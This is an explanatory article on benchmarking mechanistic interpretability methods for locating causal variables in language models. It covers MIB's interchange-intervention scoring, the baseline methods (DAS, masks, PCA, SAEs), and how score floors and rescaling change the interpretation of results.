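# Benchmarking mechanistic interpretability methods on public and private test sets

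## Causal variables and how an intervention tests for them

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Many of its findings about language models are claims about where in the network a model holds some quantity that it tracks while processing a prompt, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question or the carry in a sum. Researchers call such a quantity a causal variable. It belongs to a simple hypothesised algorithm, and the model may or may not represent it internally. Benchmarks for causal variables intervene on the network at the proposed location and check whether the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced the main one, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, in *MIB* (2025). It scores methods on a public test set and a hidden one.

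### Hidden vectors, and what a probe can tell

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden vector, for each token. Llama2-7B, an open model from 2023, has 32 layers and hidden vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of ten tokens produces 320 vectors, or about 1.3 million numbers. When researchers claim to have located a causal variable, they usually specify one layer and one token position.

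Most of the work looks at the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and then adds its own output to. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) explains that later layers receive all their information about the prompt through the residual stream, so any information that affects the answer must be present at some token position in every layer. That position can change from layer to layer. In Pythia-1b, a small open model, they tracked the negation in "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", which makes "any" a possible next word. The negation appeared at "that" in the early layers, at the auxiliary verb in the middle layers and at the main verb in the later ones.

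The traditional way to look for a variable in a hidden vector is to train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier that predicts the variable's value from the vector. High accuracy shows that the vector contains enough information to work out the value, but not that the model uses that information. For example, suppose a model is adding two numbers and the vector holds only their ones digits, each along its own direction. A linear probe could predict the carry perfectly by adding the two digits and comparing the sum with ten. The addition would then happen in the probe, and the model might reach its answer in some other way.

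Arora and colleagues tested whether a language model uses the directions that linear probes find in its hidden vectors. They copied the value along a probe's direction from the model's run on one sentence into its run on another, then measured how far the odds moved towards the first sentence's next word. On a logarithmic scale where 0 means no effect, probe directions in Pythia-1b averaged 3.66 over 29 grammatical tasks, and random directions averaged 0.03. The intervention therefore showed that the model uses something the probes had found, which probing alone could not establish. Directions trained specifically to change the model's answer scored 10.74, but much of this lead came from the training itself. When Arora and colleagues replaced the correct next words with arbitrary ones, such as "dog" and "give", the trained directions could still make the model produce them. After subtracting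 this control effect, the probes scored higher than the trained directions, 4.24 to 3.34.

### From a hypothesised algorithm to a predicted answer

An intervention is a test only if researchers can predict its result in advance. The prediction comes from a high-level causal model, which is the hypothesised algorithm written as variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a 2025 paper on whether such explanations are unique, classifies this approach as "what-then-where", meaning that researchers first choose an algorithm and then search the network for its variables.

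For two-digit addition, MIB's causal model is the method children learn at school. It splits each number into a tens digit and a ones digit. The carry is 1 if the ones digits add up to ten or more, and 0 otherwise. The last digit of the answer is the sum of the ones digits with any ten dropped, and the digits before it are the sum of the tens digits plus the carry. The main text of the MIB paper gives the threshold for the carry as "greater than 10", which would get 5 + 5 wrong, but its appendix has the correct rule.

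The test itself takes two prompts. The base input is the prompt that the model has to answer, and the counterfactual input is a second prompt that supplies a value to copy. An interchange intervention runs the base input while replacing part of the internal state with its value from the counterfactual run; many papers call the same operation activation patching. Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with "17+25=" as the base input and "30+47=" as the counterfactual:

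1. Run the causal model on 30+47. The ones digits, 0 and 7, add up to 7, so the carry is 0.
2. Run it on 17+25. The ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1, and the answer is 42.
3. Run it on 17+25 again, but set the carry to the 0 from the first step. The last digit is still 2, since it does not depend on the carry. The tens digit falls to 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, and the predicted answer is 32.
4. Now turn to the language model. Run it on 30+47 and save the part of the hidden vector that supposedly holds the carry. Run it on 17+25, overwrite the same part with the saved values, and let the remaining layers finish.

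If the language model answers 32, the result supports the claimed location, even though 32 is the wrong sum. The model would have answered 42 if the intervention had done nothing, and 77 if it had transferred everything about the counterfactual prompt. An answer of 32 is consistent with a location that transfers the carry without changing the digits.

Copying a value from a second run also has an advantage over choosing one by hand, because the copied value is at least one that the model produced itself. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu et al., 2024) points out that most values a researcher could insert never occur in the model for any input, so the model's response to them reveals little about its normal operation.

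One pair of prompts is weak evidence, so the benchmarks repeat the experiment over many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the language model and the causal model agree. In the underlying theory, called causal abstraction, a causal model is an abstraction of a network if every intervention on the causal model's variables has the same effect as the matching intervention on the network. Large trained networks rarely meet that standard fully, and IIA measures how close they come.

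### Featurizers

"The part of the hidden vector" in step 4 can be hard to identify. Selecting a few of the vector's numbers often fails because a concept can be spread over many numbers, each of which can also contribute to other concepts.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) shows this with a network small enough to check by hand. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. The causal model has one variable for each input. If we copy the first variable's value from the counterfactual input (1, 1) into the base input (0, 1), the causal model has two true inputs and predicts "true".

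In the network, the base input gives h₁ = −0.34 and h₂ = 0.94, while the counterfactual gives h₁ = 0.60. Copying only h₁ from the counterfactual into the base run gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs "false" and the hypothesis seems to fail. But the first input is spread across both hidden units. If we rotate both hidden vectors back by 20 degrees, copy the first coordinate, and rotate the result forward again, the hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28. The total is then 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, and the network outputs "true".

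The rotation in this example is a featurizer, which Mueller and colleagues define as an invertible function that maps a hidden vector to a new set of coordinates. A claim about where a variable is located also lists the coordinates that supposedly hold it. The intervention applies the function to the base and counterfactual vectors, copies the listed coordinates from the counterfactual into the base, and applies the inverse function before the model continues. Because the function is invertible, the model runs exactly as before if nothing is copied. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) divides the new coordinates into a subspace for each variable and one leftover subspace for activity that is irrelevant to the behaviour under study.

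A second experiment by Geiger and colleagues shows how much the choice of coordinates can matter. They trained a network on a task with four objects, where the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. They hypothesized that the network first works out whether each pair matches. The network's first layer agreed with this hypothesis on up to 100 percent of interventions with learned rotations, and up to 73 percent with groups of ordinary neurons. (These are the best of three runs, on the training data.) A rival hypothesis, that the layer only stores the first object, stayed at about 50 percent, which is chance level, even with learned rotations. So learning a rotation did not make every hypothesis fit, at least in a network this small.

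The same paper also shows that a perfect score can mislead. Geiger and colleagues tested BERT, an older language model, for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". IIA reached 100 percent, but they could split the subspace almost perfectly into a representation of one word and a representation of the other. The subspace stored the two words rather than the relation between them, which later layers could derive.

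### How the baseline methods choose what to interchange

MIB's five baseline methods differ in how they obtain coordinates, how they select among those coordinates, and how much they use the causal model during training.

Whole-state patching, which MIB calls Full Vector, requires no training and uses the causal model only for scoring. It interchanges the entire hidden vector without transforming it first, so it cannot separate two variables that share that vector.

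Desiderata-based masking (DBM) keeps the ordinary coordinates and learns which of them to interchange. Each coordinate gets an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, and the intervention mixes the base and counterfactual values in that proportion. Training adjusts the weights to bring the model's answer closer to the one the causal model predicts. Meanwhile, a temperature setting gradually forces each weight to 0 or 1, until each coordinate is either copied or left alone. The literature, including MIB's appendix, also expands DBM as "differential binary masking".

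Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It uses no labels, so it doesn't link any direction to the carry or to any other variable. Mueller and colleagues make this link by training a DBM mask over the principal components. The causal model determines which components the mask selects but doesn't affect the components themselves.

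Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are also used in two steps, one that learns the features and one that selects among them. An SAE is a network trained without labels to represent a hidden vector with a few active features from a large dictionary; the ones that Huang and colleagues trained for RAVEL turned 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features. For MIB, Mueller and colleagues took ready-made SAEs from two public collections, GemmaScope and LlamaScope. An SAE is not strictly invertible, because its reconstruction of the vector is never exact, so Mueller and colleagues add the reconstruction error on the base input back in after each intervention. To select features, they again used DBM, whereas Huang and colleagues had selected PCA and SAE features with a classifier that predicts the variable from the features. Papers describe PCA and SAEs as "unsupervised" because the features are learned without labels,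 but both benchmarks use labels of some kind to select them.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the causal model to learn directions in the hidden vector for a particular variable. It starts from random perpendicular directions, interchanges the values along them, and adjusts the directions by gradient descent so that the answer after the intervention comes closer to the causal model's prediction. The language model's own weights stay frozen. Because DAS learns the directions for one variable, it needs no later selection step, but the researcher must fix the number of directions beforehand. Mueller and colleagues used 16 for the carry and half the width of the residual stream for the answer token in multiple-choice questions. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) presents a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns this number during training with a mask.

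DAS therefore optimises the same quantity that the benchmark reports, so a lead over SAEs or PCA is partly due to supervision. For this reason, Mueller and colleagues find it unsurprising that DAS does best, and they treat its performance as a target for unsupervised methods.

### Why researchers built shared benchmarks

Until 2024 there was little basis for comparing these methods, because researchers typically tested their own methods on datasets and metrics they had created for the purpose. Mueller and colleagues similarly report that most papers on methods or metrics for circuits, the subnetworks that carry out a task, cover one or two tasks and one or two models. A method may look better under those conditions only because it was tested on an easier dataset.

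Two benchmarks from 2024 addressed this for causal variables, each within a narrow domain. CausalGym scores how strongly an intervention along a single direction shifts the odds between two possible next words, over 29 tasks on English grammar. RAVEL covers facts and scores whether an intervention changes one attribute of an entity without changing the others. For example, copying the "continent" feature from a sentence about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia", but the model should still say that people in Paris speak French. The final score averages the success rates for changing the target attribute and preserving the others, so copying every feature raises the first rate but lowers the second.

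MIB (2025) scores how well interventions on a language model match those on a causal model. It covers a wider range of material: multiple-choice questions, school science questions, addition, part of RAVEL, and sentences in which the model must work out who received an object. It has a separate track for circuits. Later in 2025, the organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the analysis of language models, ran an open competition based on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. One team entered the causal-variable track, with two methods.

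## How MIB scores a submission

Teams entering MIB's causal-variable track upload a claim about where a language model holds a variable, along with the functions needed to test it. The organisers, rather than the teams, compute the scores by running interchange interventions on examples the teams have not seen.

### What a team uploads

The files go into a repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Arad and colleagues write that, for each causal variable, a team must supply a trained featurizer, its trained inverse, and the indices of the coordinates that hold the variable. If the featurizer is not one of the baseline types, the team adds Python code to save and load it. A team can also add a script that picks the token position for each prompt, which helps when the relevant word's position varies between prompts. The competition's call for entries, BlackboxNLP's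 *Shared Task* (2025), asked every team for both scripts. It allowed two submissions a week, not counting any that failed the format checks.

The organisers published a sample for teams to copy, mib-bench's *mib-causalvariable-example*. This 86-megabyte repository contains two short scripts and one folder of trained files. The folder's name gives the task (multiple-choice questions with four options), the model (Gemma-2) and the variable ("answer_pointer", the position of the correct option).

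A submission can include a separate claim for each layer. According to Mueller and colleagues, each claim specifies a hidden vector, a featurizer for that vector, and the coordinates that correspond to the variable. The vector usually comes from the residual stream, but it can also be the output of an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens.

MIB attaches fixed counterfactual inputs to every base input, so teams do not choose the test pairs. Two methods for finding the same variable in the same model are therefore tested on the same interventions.

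### The formula for interchange intervention accuracy

For most tasks the score is the IIA. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that Arad and colleagues use, the formula is:

IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[ N(b; Π ← c) = H(b; X ← c) ]

- D is the set of test pairs, and |D| is the number of pairs in it. The sum Σ runs over all of them.
- b is the base input of a pair and c is its counterfactual input.
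- H is the high-level causal model and X is the variable under test. H(b; X ← c) is the answer that the causal model gives to b when X takes the value it has for c.
- N is the language model and Π is the list of coordinates that supposedly hold X. N(b; Π ← c) is the language model's answer to b when those coordinates take the values they have for c.
- 1[ ] equals 1 if the two answers inside the brackets are the same, and 0 if they differ.

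The formula uses the featurizer only in N(b; Π ← c), because Π lists coordinates that the featurizer produces. The causal model needs no featurizer because its variables are explicit and the program can set one directly.

Each pair counts as a full success or a full failure. If the causal model predicts 32 and the language model answers 33, the pair adds nothing to the score, just as if the language model had answered with an unrelated word. Confidence doesn't affect the score either, so a model that barely prefers the predicted answer gets the same credit as one that strongly prefers it.

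Arad and colleagues call this score "faithfulness", but MIB's circuit track uses that word for how much of the full model's preference for the correct answer remains when only the circuit is intact. Circuit faithfulness is a ratio of differences between output scores, and it can exceed 1, which is the maximum for an IIA because an IIA is a share of test pairs. Scores from the two tracks are therefore not comparable, even when both are called faithfulness.

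### Multiple-choice questions

In MIB's simplest task, the model answers a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, which the prompt has already stated. Arad and colleagues give the example "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with the options A. gray, B. black, C. white and D. brown. The model only has to find the matching option and output its letter.

The causal model does this in two steps, each with its own variable. The first variable is the answer position, written X_Order in papers. The model sets it by comparing the colour in the question with each option and taking the position of the match, here the fourth. The second variable is the answer letter, O_Answer. The model sets it to the letter printed at that position, here D, and outputs that letter.

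The two variables are hard to tell apart in ordinary multiple-choice questions, because the fourth option is always D. MIB therefore uses three kinds of counterfactual input. One moves the correct option, another replaces the letters A to D with random letters, and the third does both. The table below applies invented examples of each to the brown-box question, whose unmodified answer is D.

| Counterfactual options | Its correct answer | Prediction if the position is copied | Prediction if the letter is copied |
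|---|---|---|---|
| A. gray, B. brown, C. white, D. black | B, in second place | B | B |
| K. gray, P. black, T. white, W. brown | W, in fourth place | D | W |
| K. gray, P. brown, T. white, W. black | P, in second place | B | P |

In the third row, copying the position makes the causal model choose the base prompt's second option, so it predicts that option's letter, B. Copying the letter instead makes it predict P, even though no option in the base prompt has that letter. An intervention with no effect would leave the answer at D. Because the three outcomes differ, this pair can show which variable the coordinates encode.

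The other two kinds of pair are less informative on their own. In the first row, a featurizer that copies the letter passes the test for position. In the second row, the position does not change, so the correct answer when testing a position featurizer is the original one, which an intervention that does nothing would also produce.

A useful pair of inputs has to differ in more than the variable of interest, and the causal model has to predict that copying the variable does not transfer the other differences. If the pair differed in nothing else, copying the entire hidden vector would work as well as copying the right coordinates, and the test could not show that a method had isolated anything. A common description of such data omits this requirement. According to BlackboxNLP, most methods start from pairs that differ only in the variable of interest.

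### School science questions

The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) is an older set of multiple-choice, grade-school science questions. MIB keeps its four-option format and its Easy and Challenge parts. Arad and colleagues treat the two parts separately because models are much less accurate on the Challenge questions.

The variables are again the answer position and the answer letter, and the counterfactual inputs again move the correct option, change the letters, or do both. For colours, the causal model can find the correct position with a one-line rule that compares words, but no comparably simple rule can answer a science question, so the causal model for ARC takes the correct option from the answer key. A high score on ARC would therefore show that a method had located the position of the model's chosen option within the model, but it would not test any hypothesis about how the model chose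 that option.

### Two-digit addition

For addition, MIB scores only the carry, although the causal model also contains the digits of both numbers and of the answer. The prompts are written as questions, such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" The circuit track includes subtraction, but the reported causal-variable results cover only addition.

The pair from the previous section, 17+25 with 30+47 as the counterfactual, can also show whether a method has found the carry or the ones digits that determine it. A method could easily confuse the two, because the carry depends entirely on those digits. Copying the carry alone should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. If the chosen coordinates also hold both ones digits, the intervention would replace 7 and 5 with 0 and 7, which removes the carry and changes the last digit of the answer to 7, so the model would answer 37.

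A pair is less informative if both sums have a carry or neither does, because copying the carry changes nothing and the predicted answer is the correct answer to the base sum. Of the 100 possible combinations of ones digits, 45 produce a carry, so two sums with random digits have different carries in just under half of cases. MIB's addition data include random counterfactuals and a set built so that the carry differs.

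When the carry does differ, the causal model predicts an answer ten higher or ten lower than the correct one, which sometimes changes the number of digits. For example, the correct answer to 57+45 is 102, but setting the carry to 0 changes the prediction to 92. The language model has to produce the whole predicted number, so a correct tens digit followed by a wrong last digit scores zero.

### Attributes of cities

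MIB uses the part of RAVEL about cities and scores three variables: a city's country, continent and language. The causal model looks up all three from the city's name, then outputs the one needed to complete the prompt. For "Paris is on the continent of", it outputs "Europe".

To test the continent variable, the organisers copy it from a prompt that mentions another city. If that city is Cairo, the causal model now has a Paris that lies in Africa but is still in France and still speaks French. The predicted output depends on the question in the base prompt:

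- If the prompt asks for the continent, the answer should change to "Africa".
- If it asks for the country or the language, the answer should stay "France" or "French".

These are RAVEL's two original requirements expressed as a causal model. MIB does not need a separate success rate for each, because the causal model predicts an answer in both cases.

Some of the counterfactual prompts ask about an attribute of the second city, and others are sentences from Wikipedia that only mention it. The Wikipedia sentences are a harder test of whether the featurizer has found something about the city itself. To answer a prompt that asks for Cairo's continent, the model has to bring the answer to the end of the prompt, where an intervention could pick it up as a next word, but it doesn't need to do this for an ordinary sentence about Cairo.

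A city's country almost always determines its continent and usually determines its main language. The causal model leaves out these links and allows combinations such as "in Egypt, in Europe, French-speaking". If a language model derived the continent from the country, changing the country would also change the continent, so the model would fail the test for the country variable even if the coordinates held the country exactly.

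### Indirect object identification

The last task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to find it is to notice which name occurs twice and choose the other one.

The causal model has two variables for this. One, the token signal, records which name is repeated (John). The other, the position signal, records whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening pair (second). Both point to Mary here. Rearranging the names separates them:

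- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to" has the same repeated name in a different position.
- "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave an apple to" has a different repeated name in the same position.
- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to" differs in both.

IIA works badly for these variables because neither determines the answer alone. Each one pushes the model towards a name, and the model favours the name with the stronger total. A language model gives every candidate for the next word a raw score, called a logit. MIB's causal model predicts the difference between the two names' logits as a weighted sum of the signals.

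Suppose the token signal contributes 1 to the gap in favour of Mary and the position signal contributes 2, for a total of 3. An intervention that reverses the token signal should reduce the gap to −1 + 2 = 1. The model would still answer Mary, so IIA would be the same for a perfect intervention on the token signal as for one that did nothing.

MIB therefore compares the gaps themselves. For each pair, it subtracts the gap the causal model predicts from the language model's gap after the intervention, squares the difference, and averages the squares over all pairs. With the weights above, an intervention with no effect leaves the gap at 3 when the prediction is 1, so its squared error is 4, and a perfect intervention has an error of 0.

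Lower scores are better on this task, unlike on the other four. The errors also depend on the size of a model's logits, so they can't be averaged with the accuracies, and an error of 4 may be large for one model and small for another. The causal model for this task is also less independent of the language model. In the arithmetic task, the rule for a carry comes from school arithmetic, but no outside theory gives the weights of the two signals here, so they have to be fitted to the language model's behaviour.

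### Dropping the inputs that the model gets wrong

Before scoring, MIB removes inputs that the language model answers incorrectly without any intervention. The causal model always solves its task, so the comparison makes sense only where the language model solves it too. Suppose a language model answers 17+25 with 43. After a perfect interchange that sets the carry to 0, it might answer 33 where the causal model predicts 32, and the pair would count as a failure of the featurizer even though the error came from the language model's addition. If the language model answers the counterfactual input incorrectly, the value that the intervention copies may itself be wrong.

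The filter limits the scores to inputs that the model handles correctly, so they do not measure what happens inside the model when it fails.

MIB covers four models: Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), and GPT-2 Small (117 million). Arad and colleagues write that they and the original team focused on combinations of model and task with at least 75 percent accuracy. The filter can still drop many pairs when a model meets this threshold. For example, if a model answers exactly 75 percent of prompts correctly, and its errors on the two prompts of a pair are independent, it would answer both correctly in only about 56 percent of random pairs, and the filter would drop the rest.

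### Token positions, layers and the two reported numbers

A model can encode a variable at different token positions in different layers, so each baseline method is tried at several positions. For multiple-choice questions, the two positions in the sample submission are the letter of the correct option and the last token of the prompt.

The last token is easy to find, but the position of the correct letter varies between prompts. In the sample, mib-bench's *token_position.py* finds it by running the causal model on the prompt to get the correct letter. It then searches the prompt from the start for that letter standing alone as a capital and returns the position of the first match. The script therefore uses the correct answer to choose the location before the featurizer runs.

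The search can also return the wrong position. In the question about the brown box, the first standalone capital letter is the article in "A box is brown". If the correct option is A, the script returns the article's position instead of the option's. A team that copied the sample without changes would intervene on the wrong token in such prompts.

For each layer, MIB keeps the token position with the highest accuracy. Published tables then give the mean over all layers and sets of counterfactual inputs, followed by the score at the best layer, usually in parentheses.

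Suppose a model has four layers. From the first layer to the last, interventions at the correct letter score 80, 70, 40 and 30 percent, and interventions at the last token score 20, 40, 90 and 60 percent. MIB keeps the higher score at each layer, which gives 80, 70, 90 and 60. Their mean is 75 and the highest is 90, so the table entry is "75 (90)". The two positions have means of only 55 and 52.5, so an entry of 75 does not mean that a method can follow the variable at one token through the whole network.

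The best layer's score shows whether a method can isolate the variable at any layer. The mean shows how well the method does across the network, including layers where the model may not have computed the variable yet or has already used it.

### What the baselines scored

Arad and colleagues reprint the baseline results for multiple-choice questions, addition and RAVEL. They leave out ARC and indirect object identification because no team entered those tasks. The table below shows some of the reprinted results as percentages, with the mean over layers first and the best layer's score in parentheses. "DBM on PCA" and "DBM on SAE" are masks over principal components and SAE features, respectively.

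| Variable and model | DAS | DBM | DBM on PCA | DBM on SAE | Whole-state patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, Gemma-2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Answer position, Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Answer position, Qwen-2.5 | 78 (100) | 60 (99) | 54 (100) | none | 49 (99) |
| Answer letter, Gemma-2 | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
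| Carry, Gemma-2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Continent, Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Country, Gemma-2 | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |

Mueller and colleagues' main conclusion is that DAS generally performs best. The reprinted results strongly support this, with DAS having the highest mean in 13 of the 14 combinations of variable and model. The exception is the carry variable in Gemma-2, where all five methods are within four points of one another. DAS also did well on the multiple-choice task, which has only about 100 training examples.

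DAS leads less consistently at the best layer. It is alone in first place in nine of the 14 combinations, ties in two and falls behind in three. For the answer letter in Gemma-2, whole-state patching reaches 100 percent and DAS 97. The hidden vector at the last token of the last layer is used only to determine the next word, so copying all of it makes the model output the counterfactual's letter, which is also what the causal model predicts. In Qwen-2.5, whole-state patching reaches 99 percent even for the answer position. At one layer, an entire hidden vector seems to work as a pointer to the correct option, so a featurizer has little left to separate.

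Mueller and colleagues expected DAS to lead because it is supervised, but supervision alone cannot explain its advantage over DBM, which trains its mask on the same predictions. DBM can only choose among existing coordinates, while DAS can rotate them first. DAS leads DBM by 14 points in the mean for answer position in Gemma-2, and this gap is better evidence that the variable lies along directions that do not line up with individual coordinates.

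The paper's second conclusion is that masks over ordinary coordinates and over principal components are also strong methods. The evidence for principal components is mixed. Their mean is lower than the mean for ordinary coordinates in all 14 combinations, and in four it is also lower than the mean for whole-state patching, which involves no learning. Principal components look stronger at the best layer, where they score 81 percent for answer position in Gemma-2, for example.

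The third conclusion, which attracted the most debate, is that SAE features are no better than the ordinary coordinates of the hidden vector. This comparison is relatively clean because both sides use DBM for selection and differ only in their coordinates. It covers 12 combinations, since the two SAE collections include no SAEs for Qwen-2.5. SAE features have the lower mean in all 12, by 1 to 12 points.

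Mueller and colleagues make one exception, for the continent variable in Gemma-2, but the reprinted numbers give it little support. SAE features lead there only at the best layer, 72 to 71, and trail in the mean, 64 to 66. SAE features also lead by one point at the best layer for the language variable and for the carry in Gemma-2, but the project page lists neither as an exception. Without repeated runs, a one-point lead is too small to count as a real advantage in any of the three cases.

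The project page also describes SAEs as highly variable, sometimes close to the best method and sometimes close to the worst. On a single task with Llama-3.1, SAE features at the best layer score 99 percent for the answer letter, one point below the top score, but 65 percent for the answer position, the lowest of the five methods.

Mueller and colleagues conclude from these results that MIB allows meaningful comparisons, and they say it increases their confidence that the field has made real progress. In the causal-variable track, the strongest support comes from the answer-position variable in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, where DAS beats whole-state patching by more than 30 points on average and by 16 and 23 points at the best layer. The carry variable in Gemma-2 offers almost no support, because DAS gains two points on average and nothing at the best layer.

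## What a score means: floors, ceilings and averages

In MIB's baseline results for Gemma-2, DAS scores 77 percent for the answer position and 75 percent for the continent of a city. These similar scores have different floors. The floor is the score an intervention would get if it left the model's output unchanged, which is about 33 percent for the answer position and about 61 percent for the continent. The floors differ because the two variables have different mixes of test pairs.

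### Where the floor comes from

MIB keeps only inputs that the language model answers correctly, so an intervention with no effect agrees with the causal model on every test pair where the causal model predicts the base input's original answer, and fails on the rest. The floor is therefore the share of test pairs whose answer should stay the same.

MIB uses three kinds of counterfactual input. For the answer position, only the kind that just replaces the letters leaves the answer unchanged. A method that does nothing therefore scores 100 percent on that kind and 0 on the other two, so the floor is 33.3 percent if the three kinds have equal weight. In one Gemma-2 test set, the filter left 50 pairs that move the option, 35 that replace the letters and 37 that do both. Pooling all 122 pairs would lower the floor to 35/122, or 29 percent.

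Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, measured floors on MIB's data. The paper is mainly about PSI, a relative of DAS that trains a subspace towards the language model's own probabilities for a list of possible answers, instead of towards the answer that a causal model predicts. They compared PSI with controls that learn nothing, including one that makes no change and another, the random subspace, that interchanges as many directions as DAS but picks them at random. For the answer position, making no change scored 33.3 percent at the location they tested in Gemma-2, and random subspaces scored 33 percent in all three models. When they labelled the options with digits, on which the model makes some mistakes, the no-change control fell to 32.0 percent. Two wrong answers among 50 letter-replacement pairs would produce exactly this score.

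An intervention that changes nothing scores about 50 percent on MIB's random addition pairs, because two random sums have the same carry with probability 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505. It scores 0 on the pairs built so that the carry differs, so its average across the two sets is about 25 percent. Random subspaces averaged 26 percent in both Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1.

For cities, half of the test pairs are used with a question about the attribute under test and half with a question about another attribute, whose answer should not change. A method that changes no answers gets the second half right, so the floor is at least 50. Random subspaces in Gemma-2 scored 50 for the country, 55 for the language and 61 for the continent. These scores probably differ because the two cities in a pair sometimes share the attribute, so copying it should not change the answer. If the cities shared a continent in 22 percent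 of the pairs that test the continent, the floor would rise by 11 points, to 61.

A random subspace can score higher than doing nothing. All three kinds of multiple-choice counterfactual normally change the answer letter, so doing nothing should score close to zero for that variable, but random subspaces averaged 19 percent in Gemma-2, 16 percent in Llama-3.1 and 7 percent in Qwen-2.5. This is probably because the subspaces for the letter have so many directions. Of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma-2's residual stream, DAS uses 16 for the answer position but half for the letter, and even a random half of a vector can transfer much of what the vector contains. The random subspace is the stricter control for the letter, because it shows how much a method gains from choosing its directions well.

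The same variable can also have different floors on different pairs. On MIB's pairs for the ARC science questions, random subspaces scored 33 percent for the answer position. Muratore and Mathis paired 1,178 ARC questions at random and checked whether Gemma-2 gave its own answer to the counterfactual question. Without any intervention, it did so in 25.6 percent of pairs, about the rate expected with four options. PSI reached 95 percent on these pairs but only 70 percent on MIB's, a gap far too large for the difference in floors to explain. The random pairs are probably easier because questions in their original form usually share the labels A to D, so copying the letter works as well as copying the position.

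### Scores relative to the floor

To compare variables, one can express a score as the share of the distance between the floor and 100 that a method covers:

rescaled score = (score − floor) / (100 − floor)

The table below applies this formula to each baseline's average score over layers, using the random-subspace scores as floors. All the inputs are whole percentages, so differences of one or two points mean little.

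| Variable and model | Floor | DAS | DBM | DBM on PCA | DBM on SAE | Whole-state patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, Gemma-2 | 33 | 66 | 45 | 28 | 27 | 16 |
| Answer position, Llama-3.1 | 33 | 66 | 49 | 30 | 37 | 19 |
| Carry, Gemma-2 | 26 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 26 | 38 | 28 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Continent, Gemma-2 | 61 | 36 | 13 | 5 | 8 | −33 |
| Country, Gemma-2 | 50 | 14 | 6 | −6 | −2 | −2 |
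| Language, Gemma-2 | 55 | 16 | −2 | −11 | −4 | −22 |

Rescaling lowers the DAS score in Gemma-2 from 31 to 7 on the carry and from 57 to 14 on the country. It also changes the order of the variables. The published mean for the carry in Llama-3.1 is 54, slightly below the 57 for the country in Gemma-2, but after rescaling it is 38, far above the country's 14.

The ranking of methods within each row stays the same, so Mueller and colleagues' finding that DAS generally leads is unaffected. Their finding about SAEs has less support than you might expect from the number of comparisons. For both the country and the language variables, in both Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, masks over SAE features and masks over principal components average below a random subspace. Masks over ordinary coordinates score within three points of the floor in these four cases. These results are weak evidence about which coordinates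 suit the variable, because none of the masks does much better than an arbitrary choice of directions.

The negative numbers are possible because an intervention can change answers that should have stayed the same. Whole-state patching does this most, since it transfers everything in the vector. Muratore and Mathis observed an extreme case in which the counterfactual's options had letters and the base prompt's options had digits. Copying the entire vector scored 7 percent for the answer position, while making no change scored 32 percent. In 44 percent of pairs, the model output the counterfactual's letter, which was not one of the base prompt's options.

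Controls matter even more for indirect object identification, because MIB scores it by squared error, which has no fixed maximum. For the position signal in GPT-2 Small, the error is 16.19 with no change, 5.87 with a random subspace and 2.20 to 2.29 with the trained methods. For the token signal, the corresponding errors are 5.39, 3.69 and 2.08 to 3.26. An error of 3 would therefore be poor for a trained method on the position signal but ordinary on the token signal. When Muratore and Mathis scored the token signal by accuracy instead, making no change already gave 100 percent, so the floor equaled the ceiling and the rescaling formula would divide by zero.

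### Pairs that should change and pairs that should not

Rescaling corrects for the mix of pairs, but a single number still doesn't show which kind of pair a method gets wrong. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, propose two test sets for each variable, a sensitivity set in which the counterfactual input changes the variable's value and an invariance set in which it doesn't. They separate the two because earlier work, including MIB, mixed them. If most pairs in a test set require no change, a method that has found nothing can still get a high average. RAVEL's two success rates are a precedent for this separation.

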